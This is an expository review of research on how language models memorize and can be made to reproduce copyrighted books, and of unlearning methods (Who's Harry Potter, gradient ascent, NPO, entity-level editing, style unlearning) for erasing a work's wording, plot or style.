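In 2026 researchers publicly disagreed about a measure that counted much shorter matches. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that modified versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. They divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, gave the model a detailed summary of each excerpt and had it write the passage 100 times. Whenever an output shared five or more consecutive words with any part of the book, they marked those words as covered, excluding five-word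 stretches that also appeared in the prompt. The reported percentage is the share of the book's words marked across all the outputs.

A. Feder Cooper, a Yale computer scientist who led several of the memorization studies in this section, published a critique of the paper in September after prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing it. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) accepts the longest matches as genuine, including unbroken passages of about 460 words, but objects to the coverage figure.

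Five words can match by coincidence, especially when the procedure generates about 100 times as much text as the book contains. A matching phrase that occurs six times in the book also counts six times. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no output shared more than 20 consecutive words with the excerpt it was meant to reproduce.

The summaries may also have leaked the wording. Cooper invents a summary in which a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam decide to go down to the marsh. A model could easily write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and if the book had the same eight words, they would count as memorized. The filter would remove nothing, because the summary never has five of those words in a row. Measuring how often this happens would require running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training,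 which Liu and colleagues had not done. In one comparison that they described as showing near-zero extraction, coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was still 19.4%.

Liu and colleagues don't appear to have published a separate reply. Their revised paper of November 6, 2026 does not cite the critique, but it includes relevant figures. Matches of five to nine words account for 76.6–89.8% of coverage, and matches of 50 words or more account for only 1.7–5.6%. The paper also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Pairs of unrelated books covered 0.9% of each other on average, and outputs written for one book covered 11.1% of an unrelated one, compared with averages of 35% and 49% in the main experiments.

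Coincidence alone doesn't explain the results. But the chance estimate can't measure leakage, because the prompts behind those outputs summarized a different book. To test for leakage, the revised paper checks whether summaries that shared more with the original passage led to longer matches, and it finds almost no correlation. This suggests that leakage doesn't explain the long matches, but it doesn't test the five-word runs that make up most of the coverage. The models had clearly memorized long passages from some books, but the 85–90% figure is not a good estimate of how much of a book they had memorized. It is an even worse estimate of how much a reader could recover, because the matches are scattered through other text and nobody could put them in order without a copy of the book.

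A five-word measure is also a poor test of unlearning. A model that has lost all of a novel's wording but still knows the plot will happen to use some of the author's short phrases when it retells the story. The score would stay well above zero, and a developer trying to lower it might damage the model's knowledge of the book.

### How unevenly models memorize books

Cooper and colleagues' earlier study of 200 books also measured coverage, but it counted only exact 50-token runs. They drew half of the books at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, and chose the other half themselves, including famous and obscure titles and works by the authors who sued Meta. They tested 14 models, including several generations of Meta's Llama and models from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. For each book they moved a window forward ten characters at a time, which produced about 27,000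 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

Average memorization rates are almost useless for judging a particular book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, and its coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books, yet it had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Results for the same book also varied widely between models of similar size. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49% in Llama 3.1 70B but about 4% in a DeepSeek model and 6% in one from Alibaba. A developer therefore can't rely on a low average, or on another company's results, to show that a model won't reproduce the novel named in a removal request.

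Prompt length also affected how much text could be extracted. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts, which are roughly two printed pages long. A model that passes a test with short prompts may therefore still fail when someone pastes in a page or two. Some sections of other books could not be extracted at any prompt length.

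These probabilities can add up to a near-complete copy of a book, as they did with the first Harry Potter novel. The model wrote 50 tokens at a time and worked from at most the last 3,000, so the opening words soon dropped out of the prompt. It tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the researchers added the next chapter heading, which was the only help it needed. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the result scored 0.992 against the original. Most of the differences were in spacing, capital letters and the marking of italics, though the model also occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. Because of these differences, the two complete texts would still fail an exact-match test.

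### Copies that pass an exact test

If a model changes one word in every 30, a test for exact runs of 50 tokens will find nothing, even if the model copies the whole book this way. About 97% of the words would still be the author's. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramer and colleagues objected to exact-match definitions of memorization for this kind of reason, and noted that some deployed defenses relied on them. Lemley and Cooper point out that such copies can also infringe copyright.

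Near-verbatim copying is harder to measure than exact copying because a passage has so many possible variants. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing just two tokens in a 50-token passage can produce more than a trillion. Random sampling avoids listing the variants, but a reliable estimate for a rarely produced passage can take about 100,000 samples. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that takes about as much computation as 20 samples. It builds continuations one token at a time and keeps only the 20 most probable at each step. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of all the continuations it has found within five edits of the original.

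For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model's greedy output differed slightly from the book, so a test for exact matches in greedy output would have recorded no copying. Yet the model had a 14% probability of producing the exact text, and at least a 72% probability of producing it with at most five edits.

They also tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. The share that counted as extractable depended on both choices:

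| Match required | One greedy run | Probability of at least 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Up to five edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

The usual greedy exact test therefore found less than a quarter of the passages that the broadest test found. On Wikipedia passages written after the model's training, the rates stayed close to zero, so allowing a few edits produced few false alarms.

The gap is wider in larger models. In Llama 2 70B, 1,606 overlapping passages of *The Great Gatsby* counted as extractable only when edits were allowed, compared with 76 in the 7-billion-weight version. For 1,289 of the 1,606, the probability of an exact copy was zero. The model could choose only among its 40 most probable tokens at each step, so an exact copy was impossible whenever the book's next token was not among them. Some of the differences were trivial, such as an added space after a dash in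 a passage that the model produced in near-verbatim form with a probability of 78%.

A model treated with Obliviate will almost certainly pass a test for exact matches, and may pass even one that allows for five edits. At its standard setting, Obliviate changes about eight tokens in every 50, so a model could reproduce the other 42 and still pass either test.

### A pass criterion

No standard test exists for deciding when a developer has suppressed a book's wording. The evidence supports something like the following as a minimum:

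- Texts: test the whole work in every edition that the request covers, divided into overlapping passages of 50 tokens.
- Prompts: use the 50 tokens before each passage and then the 800 before it, reworded versions of both, and ordinary requests for the text. None of them should contain the passage itself.
- Samples: allow 1,000 attempts for each passage and prompt, or calculate the equivalent from the model's probabilities.
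- Match length: count any output within five edits of the 50 tokens, and allow more edits if the suppression method changes more tokens than that.
- Control: run the same test on a book that the model never saw, preferably a later one by the same author.

The model passes if no passage has more than a 5% chance of appearing in 1,000 attempts, or about 0.005% per attempt. Showing this by sampling alone would take nearly 60,000 attempts without a single copy, so it is better to use the model's probabilities directly if they are available. The 20-continuation search finds failures efficiently, but it can't prove a pass because it gives only a minimum for the true probability.

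The limit applies to each passage separately. The first Harry Potter novel is about 100,000 tokens long, or 2,000 passages laid end to end. If every passage were exactly at the limit, someone who made 1,000 attempts at each would expect to obtain about 100 of them. A developer who expects that many attempts should set a lower limit.

The control book shows how many matches the test produces when the model has not memorized the text. The tester first has to check the control for quotations from other works. When Cooper and colleagues used Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* as the control for *The Hunger Games*, they had to remove lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was certainly in the model's training data from other sources. If the author is dead, the best available control may be a recent book in the same genre. The developer should also test the model as it was before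 treatment. *Sandman Slim*, for example, would probably pass in many untreated models, so a pass after treatment would not show that the method worked.

Passing such a test shows only that the wording is suppressed. Cooper and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, because the model assigned those parts a higher probability than anything in a later Dan Brown novel that it had not seen. But only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% allowing up to five edits. Some of the rest was so improbable that, at a thousand attempts a second, extracting it would take longer than the age of the universe.

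A developer who claims to have removed a book's wording should show that the model finds the book no more probable than the control text. After a treatment like Obliviate, a few suppressed tokens can push the probability of a whole passage below the control's, so the tester should also supply the correct word at each changed position and check whether the model still predicts the words in between better than it predicts the control. Later fine-tuning can bring suppressed wording back, so a pass applies only to the version of the model tested.

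## Erasing a work's facts, characters and plot

A model that recites none of a novel's text in testing can still explain in detail how the novel ends. Removing that knowledge requires concept unlearning. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft made the first attempt on a work of fiction in *Who's Harry Potter?* They tried to make Llama 2 7B, a small chat model from Meta, behave as if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter books. Russinovich later co-wrote Obliviate, which suppresses only the books' wording.

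### Predicting what an ignorant model would write

Eldan and Russinovich explain why reversing training, by penalizing a model whenever it correctly predicts the next word of the Harry Potter books, is a poor way to make it forget them. If the text reads "Harry Potter went up to him and said, 'Hello. My name is'" and the next word is "Harry", the penalty would mostly teach the model to forget what people say after "my name is". For "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the original model gives almost all the probability to "Ron" and "Hermione", so penalizing one name mainly makes the other more likely.

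They therefore wanted to replace each token with the one that a model not trained on the books would have predicted. They had no such model, so they estimated its predictions by combining two techniques.

For the first, they trained a copy of the model further on the books (2.1 million tokens) and on a million tokens of machine-written discussions, blog posts and wiki-like entries about them. This *reinforced* copy turns to Harry Potter at the slightest excuse. Given only "His best friends were", it names Ron and Hermione. Tokens that score higher in the copy than in the original are likely to be ones that the books teach, so the method marks them down:

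$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha \,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}}\right)$$

Each *v* is a list of scores, one for every possible next token, which the model converts into probabilities. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula lowers a token's score only if that score rose in the reinforced copy. Eldan and Russinovich set α, which scales the penalty, to 5.

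The formula did little on its own. When the original model already gives "Ron" a very high score, further training barely raises it, so there is almost nothing to subtract. The reinforced copy may also switch to ranking "Hermione" above "Ron", in which case the formula lowers the score of "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" on top.

The second technique uses a dictionary. Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 random passages and had it list names and expressions peculiar to the series, each with a generic substitute. The dictionary had about 1,500 entries, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts", "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Jon" for "Harry". A program makes the substitutions, and the original model's scores on the altered text serve as $v_{\text{baseline}}$ in the formula.

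Take the words "Harry Potter studies", which become "Jon studies". The scores in this example are invented, but the arithmetic follows the method:

| Next token | Original model after "Jon studies" | Reinforced copy after "Harry Potter studies" | Generic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 3.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 − 5 × 4.0 = −17.0 |
| at | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.6 − 5 × 0.2 = 3.6 |
| the | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 − 0 = 4.5 |

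The word "the" has the highest generic score, so it becomes the target. The final fine-tuning trains the model to continue the original words, "Harry Potter studies", with "the". In the real experiment, 120 training steps reduced the probability of "magic" after these words from 22% to practically zero and raised that of "the" from 9% to 57%.

Eldan and Russinovich aimed to break the link between Harry Potter and magic without deleting the name itself. If a passage introduces Harry and he later says "my name is Harry", plain substitution would train the model to write the substitute name, "Jon", there. To avoid this, they left later appearances of a name out of the training and lowered the scores of substitutes for names that had already appeared.

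### Cost and claims

Eldan and Russinovich report that the fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, though they also mention half an hour on four GPUs, which is two GPU-hours. The original training took more than 184,000. They concluded that the model had effectively lost its ability to recall the Harry Potter series or write about it. On 300 prompts designed to bring out knowledge of the books, its "familiarity" score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The fine-tuned model's output described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and listed a talking cat and a dragon as his best friends. Scores on seven general benchmarks fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

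They also reported that the model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools and still supplied "Mudblood" as the insult for wizards with non-magical parents. They warned that their prompts might miss knowledge that a determined attacker could find, and released the model so that others could try to find it. They suspected that the series had been easy to erase because it has so many unusual names.

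The dictionary changes the names but keeps the events of the plot. In the altered text, a boy called Jon still leaves his unkind relatives for Mystic Academy, joins one of its houses and plays Skyball. The formula's penalty may also make some plot words less likely, but much of the training teaches the model to continue Harry's story as it would continue Jon's. A model that learns this can still tell much the same story under other names.

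### What the re-examination found

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared the released model with the original Llama 2. They began with their own version of the familiarity test, in which GPT-4 judges how correct a completion is and how closely it relates to the series. The released model scored 77% lower than the original.

Part of this effect was robust. The fine-tuned model also scored lower when prompted in Spanish or Russian, although the original model scored so low in those languages that the comparison is weak evidence. Telling the original model to pretend it knew nothing about Harry Potter also lowered its familiarity score, but less than fine-tuning did.

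Other tests brought some of the knowledge back. Familiarity rose modestly with jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's training. It also rose when the prompt included the opening lines of the first book or a general summary. After fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences (about a tenth of the series) from the first three books, the treated model scored close to the untreated original. This recovery may partly reflect new learning, since 8,000 sentences can teach any model a good deal about Harry Potter. Testing a model that had never seen the books would have shown how much was new learning, but Lynch and colleagues compared only the treated and original models.

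The trivia results were the most damaging to the method. The treated model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions and only a little worse on two-option questions. The familiarity score had probably overstated how well the method worked. A model needs to write words specific to the series to get a high familiarity score, and the fine-tuning discourages this, but it can choose the right answer from two options without writing any such words unprompted.

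Lynch and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell the right answer to a question from the wrong one. On easy questions, the probes worked as well on the treated model as on the original. The fine-tuning had therefore changed how the model continued a text about Harry Potter much more than it had changed the information about him in the model's activations.

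The treatment also noticeably reduced the model's familiarity with two subjects outside the books, English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. The loss of mythology is plainly collateral. The loss of film knowledge is collateral only if the request was to erase the novels' plot rather than everything about Harry Potter.

### Gradient ascent and NPO

Eldan and Russinovich rejected reversed training, but under the name *gradient ascent* it became a standard baseline in later experiments. Let *x* be a question, *y* the answer to forget, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives that answer. Ordinary training raises the logarithm of this probability. Gradient ascent lowers it, by minimizing

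$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. The logarithm has no lower limit, so training can always reduce this loss further. It gains as much by cutting a probability from 0.002% to 0.001% as by cutting it from 100% to 50%. Answers that the model has already lost keep pushing on the weights, and eventually the model writes gibberish.

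Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse. They studied it on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget some of them. When the model had to forget two authors, gradient ascent gave its best result after only six training steps and then deteriorated sharply. A developer would have to stop training at the right step, which varies from case to case with no clear pattern.

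Negative preference optimization, or NPO, adapts Direct Preference Optimization, the method that SUV uses to favor one continuation over another. NPO keeps the continuation to avoid and drops the one to favor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss can't fall below zero. Each forget example pushes on the weights in the same direction as in gradient ascent, but with its force multiplied by

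$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two models are identical, so *W* is 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. Suppose an answer has become a hundred times less likely. With β = 1, *W* is then about 0.02, so the example has almost stopped affecting the weights. With β = 0.1 it is still about 0.77, because a smaller β brings NPO closer to gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved for a simple classifier that the weights drift away in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

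In practice, researchers usually add ordinary training on the retain set. With this training, NPO was the only method compared that could make the model forget 20 of the 200 authors and keep most of its other abilities. It forgot them well enough that a statistical test found no significant difference between its responses about those authors and a retrained model's. The treated model typically answered in the right form but with the wrong names.

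NPO has a weakness that *Simplicity Prevails* calls reference model bias. NPO measures progress by comparing the model with the model before unlearning, and this can spread the effort badly across easy and hard examples. For example, *W* gives an answer whose probability has dropped from 90% to 9% the same weight as one that has dropped from 1% to 0.1%, although the model still gives the first answer about once in eleven tries.

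### Why a list of examples does not cover a subject

Both losses act on listed examples, so a developer who wants to erase a plot has to hope that unlearning some facts will also erase the rest. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confess What You Know*, using a model that had learned ten facts about each of 20 invented TOFU authors. They applied gradient ascent to five facts per author and checked the effect on the other five.

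| Facts | Average probability of the right answer before | After 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in the forget set | 99.5% | 31.2% |
| Same authors, but not listed | 99.6% | 62.4% |
| Other invented authors | 99.5% | 65.8% |

The unlisted facts about the same author did become less likely, but mostly because the model was getting worse in general. The likelihood of facts about unrelated authors fell almost as much.

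A short calculation explains this. Let $g_F$ be the gradient for making the forget set's answers less likely, and $g_D$ the same for some other set of facts *D*. After one small step of size η, the loss on *D* changes by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}(D) \approx \eta\,\langle g_F, g_D \rangle$$

The product in brackets is large when the two directions agree and zero when they have nothing to do with each other. Kim and colleagues found that it was about the same for the unlisted facts as for the unrelated authors. In this model, unlearning one fact about an author, such as her birthplace, had no special effect on another, such as her latest prize, although a reader would connect the two.

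Their authors were invented, and the model had learned about them only in fine-tuning. Facts about Harry Potter may be more closely connected, because they appear in thousands of training documents that mention several of them at once. The treated Llama 2 scored lower for familiarity on prompts that Lynch and colleagues wrote, which suggests that some effects carry over.

*Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that most methods erased a subject more thoroughly when the forget set covered more of what the model had learned about it, but that large forget sets reduced general ability. Size may not be the only cause. When Kim and colleagues added five facts per author that the model had never learned, the average for other invented authors fell to 41%, compared with 66% without them. The model had no knowledge of the added facts to erase, so the training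 disturbed other knowledge. A developer who copies every detail from a study guide into the forget set runs this risk, since a small model may have learned only the main events.

Kim and colleagues propose using the model's own answers to list the facts to erase. Their method prompts the model for statements about a person, splits them into single facts, and asks follow-up questions about the people and works mentioned. It then drops any fact that the model does not repeat consistently. Gradient ascent on this list lowered the model's score to 37% on the targeted authors and left it at 62% on the others. With a simpler list of recalled questions and answers, the scores were almost level, at 54% and 53%.

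### Entity-level methods in 2026

"Entity-level unlearning" means removing everything a model knows about one subject. Qiu and colleagues explain that the subject can be a person or a book, and that most methods reduce the request to a constructed list of examples. Much of the difference between recent methods is in how they build that list.

*Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) takes facts about the subject to be erased from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples such as "Jackie Chan – place of birth – Hong Kong". A fact belongs to the subject if it is one step away from the subject in the database. The method turns these facts into sentences, has a language model paraphrase them, and keeps the most informative ones, usually a few dozen.

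It then edits the weights directly instead of fine-tuning the model. Han and colleagues treat certain layers as lookup tables, in which the internal pattern for "Jackie Chan was born in" acts as a key and retrieves a value that leads to "Hong Kong". For each sentence they compute a small change to the model's internal state that makes it reply that it doesn't know. Computed separately, these changes can conflict and leave some facts intact, so a penalty pulls them toward a common direction. A single formula then gives the change to a layer's weights:

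$$\Delta = R\,K_f^{\top}\left(K_r K_r^{\top} + K_f K_f^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

*R* contains the desired changes, and $K_f$ contains the subject's keys. $K_r$ represents the keys of other knowledge, estimated from 100,000 random Wikipedia facts. Including it limits how much the edit disturbs that knowledge.

MAGE, short for Memory-grAph Guided Erasure, draws on the model's own memory. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, give it only a name, or a name with a short description. It asks the model about the subject ten times and keeps the people, works and events that come up in at least two of the ten replies. It then asks about each of those in connection with the subject, and so builds a map of associations. The strength of the link from item *u* to item *v* is

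$$w(u,v) = \frac{c(u,v)}{\sum_{v'} c(u,v')}$$

where *c*(*u*, *v*) counts how often *v* appears in replies about *u*. A program follows random paths through the map, preferring strong links, and the model turns each link it passes into a question whose answer is the subject's name. An example is "Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?", with the answer "Taylor Swift". Paths that avoid the subject supply questions about neighboring knowledge, which some training methods use as material to keep. A fact therefore belongs to the subject if this particular model tends to recall it in that connection, and the map differs from model to model.

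Both teams used RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. It asks about the person, about closely related subjects, and about general knowledge. The scores below are percentages before and after unlearning one person at a time:

| Method | Model | Facts about the person | Neighboring facts | General trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Llama 3 8B | 79.6 → 26.2 | 90.7 → 72.6 | 53.5 → 41.2 |
| Consistency-Aware Editing | Llama 3 8B | 79.6 → 15.9 | 90.7 → 72.2 | 53.5 → 52.1 |
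| MAGE's list, trained with NPO | Llama 2 7B | 67.8 → 33.0 | 69.0 → 40.4 | 40.6 → 16.6 |

The first two rows, averaged over 100 people, show that direct editing erased more than NPO and did much less damage to general trivia, but damaged neighboring knowledge just as badly. In a separate test on ten people, Han and colleagues brought the target score down to 12.9, but the neighboring score fell from 87.6 to 53.5. Their method was also weaker when a question pointed to someone without using the name. This is a serious gap for erasing a novel, because readers often describe a book's plot, such as a boy finding out he's a wizard, instead of naming the book.

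MAGE's results come from eight people and an older model, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. The training probably contributed more to the large drop in the trivia score than the list did. When Li and colleagues used the same training with a list based on Wikipedia pages, the trivia score fell slightly further, to 15.3. Gentler training with gradient ascent preserved more but erased much less, leaving the target score at 53.7.

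In a side experiment, they varied the share of true statements in the forget set from none to all, and the outcome of gradient ascent barely changed. They suggest that matching how the model tends to recall information matters more than accuracy. The format may also play a part, because every answer in the forget set is the subject's name and the training penalizes only the answer. The training could therefore work partly by making the name harder to produce. That would be of limited use against a plot, because a model can retell a plot without naming anyone.

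Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, address the damage to neighboring knowledge. Their benchmark takes facts from Wikidata and from ConceptNet, a database of commonsense relations, and their method, NEDS, erases one fact at a time. It finds ten related facts nearby in the database and uses them as anchors. NPO pushes the target fact down while ordinary training holds the anchors in place:

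$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\text{target}) + \lambda \sum_{n=1}^{10} \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}(n)$$

The weight λ sets how strongly the method preserves the anchored facts. To make a model forget that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, for example, the developer might anchor his profession and birthplace. The developer therefore specifies explicitly which fact to erase and which related facts to keep.

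Dahal and colleagues scored forgetting from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model's answers shared no words with the correct ones. On Llama 3 8B, NEDS scored 1.000 on direct questions and on questions that require several steps of reasoning. It scored only 0.725 on inverse questions, which name the prize and ask for the person. On Mistral 7B, NEDS scored 0.562 on inverse questions, below plain NPO's 0.730.

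Dahal and colleagues measured side effects by how well the answers to questions about more distant facts matched the correct ones. This score fell from 0.728 to 0.698 on Llama but rose from 0.653 to 0.839 on Mistral. Unlearning almost certainly did not teach Mistral new facts, so the score must partly reflect the form of its answers. The small drop on Llama is therefore weak evidence that the method did little harm. They also found that commonsense relations, such as what an object is used for, were harder to erase than encyclopedic facts.

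### Why plot is harder than a list of facts

Nearly all these results concern people and encyclopedic facts. A plot is harder to break into triples such as "Harry Potter – attends – Hogwarts", because it also has an order of events, causes and motives, and much of what readers remember is how these fit together. Wikidata can supply a novel's author, publication year and main characters, but hardly any of its scenes.

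Some benchmarks even treat a work's plot as knowledge the model should keep. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a test in which the plot details of a target's work count as neighboring knowledge, so a model that has forgotten Stephen King passes only if it still knows the plot details of his books. A good score on this test doesn't show that the method could erase the plot of *Carrie*, and may even be evidence that it couldn't.

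Choosing anchors also becomes awkward. The nearest neighbors of an event in a novel are the events before and after it. If a developer erases the scene in which Harry first sees the Mirror of Erised but anchors the surrounding scenes, the model may be able to infer much of what happened. If the developer wants to erase the whole plot, the surrounding scenes belong in the forget set too, and the anchors must come from elsewhere. Other fantasy novels are the natural choice, but some contain very similar events.

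The plot is also shared knowledge, and its retellings take unusually varied forms. A review may give away the ending in half a sentence, and a film may change the order of the scenes. The results on unlisted facts suggest that erasing one retelling won't reliably weaken the others. Eldan and Russinovich had favorable conditions, with the full text, a million extra tokens of discussion and hundreds of unusual names, but their model could still answer trivia questions.

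The novel also shares elements with many other books, such as an orphan with cruel relatives, a wise headmaster, a rival at school and a villain who returns from apparent death. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) offers some evidence of how a model learns such material. It compares two versions of BERT, an early language model, one trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia and novels. It then looks for passages whose missing words were easier to predict for the version trained on novels. Every top-ranked passage in the sample involved several characters talking, thinking about or touching one another, and the passages came from a range of popular genres.

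If language models in general learn about relationships between characters in this way, that knowledge doesn't come from any single novel. Even after a developer erases every name and incident unique to Harry Potter, the model can still write about an orphan who goes to a school for wizards. To prevent that, the developer would have to damage the model's ability to write about orphans, schools or wizards, which copyright gives no reason to do.

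The most direct evidence on plot comes from Scharrenberg and Sun. They fine-tuned models on English and Dutch texts, applied unlearning, and used their automated judge to compare new outputs with the passages the models should have forgotten. Average similarity fell for plot structure, scene sequence, characters and world-building. But the judge still rated some outputs "very similar" or "near-identical" on individual features, particularly characters and world-building.

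A model usually contains much less information about an obscure novel than about a famous one. Few other texts retell an obscure novel, and a developer could collect most of those that do, which may make it easier to erase. But if the forget set contains the whole plot and the model has learned only the premise, most of the training will target facts the model never learned. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, that kind of training did the most harm to everything else. The developer should therefore first test which facts about the book the model can produce, and in many cases there may be very little to erase.

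## Erasing an author's style or a genre

A model might still write like J. K. Rowling after unlearning who Harry Potter is. A developer can list the facts of a plot but can't find Rowling's style stated in any sentence of the novels. Her style consists of habits that run through all of them, and other writers share many of those habits.

### What a style is to a model

*A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to measure style with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Researchers trained a separate copy on each of eight authors, then tested how well every copy predicted unseen text by each of them. The score was the cross-entropy loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text badly:

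$$\mathcal{L}_A(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_A(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text, and $p_A$ is the probability that the copy trained on author *A* assigns to each token. An author's text always had the lowest loss under the copy trained on that author.

Copies trained only on function words (such as "the", "but" and "of") or only on content words could still tell the authors apart, though less well. Copies trained only on parts of speech did poorly. Style in this sense is a slight shift in the probabilities of many ordinary words. Some of this shift reflects subject matter, since content words include "wizard" and "whale".

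Erasing an author's style is very different from suppressing a work's wording. Obliviate stops a model from reciting a text by changing every sixth token, but a page of Rowling with every sixth word replaced would probably still sound like her.

A model can also learn much of an author's style from other authors. In the GPT-2 experiment, L. Frank Baum's writing and Ruth Plumly Thompson's proved similar. Thompson continued Baum's Oz series after his death, so the two share a fictional world and a style. If a developer deleted all of Baum's books, Thompson's would remain in the training data as a good substitute.

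Scharrenberg and Sun break style down further for PSALM, the automated judge mentioned earlier. Under writing style, it compares vocabulary, sentence structure, rhythm, rhetorical devices, paragraph organization, and tone. Under narrative voice, it compares features such as point of view, the narrator's distance from the characters, and the handling of time. Other authors share each of these features, so only the combination points to Rowling. Thousands of novels, for example, follow a single character in the third person and the past tense.

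### The PSALM experiment

Scharrenberg and Sun used PSALM to test whether unlearning removes style along with wording. They took about three works by each of eleven Dutch authors from before 1900 and had language models translate passages into modern Dutch and English. The model that did most of the translating also wrote a request for each passage, asking for the scene "in the style of" the work or author. This produced about 500 request-passage pairs, with passages of 200 to 800 tokens.

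They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small chat model from Meta, on these pairs, separately for each language. They then applied NPO, the method from the previous section that makes listed answers less likely, to a forget set of about 130 pairs. This set covered every work by some authors and only particular books by others. The retain set had about 350 pairs.

The judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-nano, compared each output with the original passage and gave one of five scores, from 0 for clearly different to 1 for nearly identical. On 50 pairs of texts written to have a known degree of similarity, 237 of 250 judgments fell within 0.2 of the intended score. This shows that the judge applies its instructions consistently, but not that a literary scholar would agree with its scores.

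In the table, "wording" is the average of exact match, ROUGE-L, and BLEU, which counts shared runs of up to four words. In cells with a slash, the first figure is for English and the second is for Dutch.

| Passages | Similarity in | Untouched model | After fine-tuning | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To forget | Wording | 0.05 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.11–0.13 |
| To forget | Style | 0.18 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.25–0.35 |
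| To forget | Characters, plot, scenes, world | 0.21 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.15–0.35 |
| To keep | Wording | 0.08 / 0.03 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.69–0.71 |
| To keep | Style | 0.30 / 0.23 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.83–0.86 |

On the forget set, exact matches fell to zero, and BLEU and ROUGE-L fell to between 0.15 and 0.20. Style scores also fell substantially but stayed above those of the untouched model. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that unlearning reduces an author's stylistic influence without eliminating it.

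### How much of that result holds up

The experiment has trouble separating style from recitation. After fine-tuning, at least nine in ten outputs were exact copies of the original passages, so they also had the original style. The style score would therefore have fallen even if NPO had only stopped the recitation. To test style separately, the researchers needed to ask for new scenes in an author's manner, but they reused the training requests, each of which the model had learned to answer with one particular passage.

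The source of the remaining similarity is also unclear. According to the description of the method, the untouched model received prompts about abstract themes, while the later models received the training requests, which mention characters and settings from the books. But an appendix describes the prompts as identical. If they differed, some of the extra similarity came from the requests themselves.

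A better comparison would be a model fine-tuned only on the works to be kept. It would probably also score above the untouched model, because it would have learned nineteenth-century storytelling from those works, in some cases from other books by the same author. The translation programs may also have given all the texts a similar style. Such a model might therefore score 0.3 as well.

Scharrenberg and Sun report that, in a statistical test, the unlearned models had not returned to the untouched model's level. But the table of results appears to compare the unlearned models with the fine-tuned ones, and only on the works to be kept. The starting score for plot in English, for example, is 0.98, while the untouched model averaged 0.27 on the measures of content. The test therefore doesn't measure whether any style remained from the forgotten works.

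They also argue that NPO reduced similarity in wording more than similarity in style, which would make style harder to unlearn. However, the untouched model's scores show that the two scales have different floors. In English, both scores ended roughly 0.1 above their respective floors. Only the Dutch results show style ending clearly further above its floor than wording.

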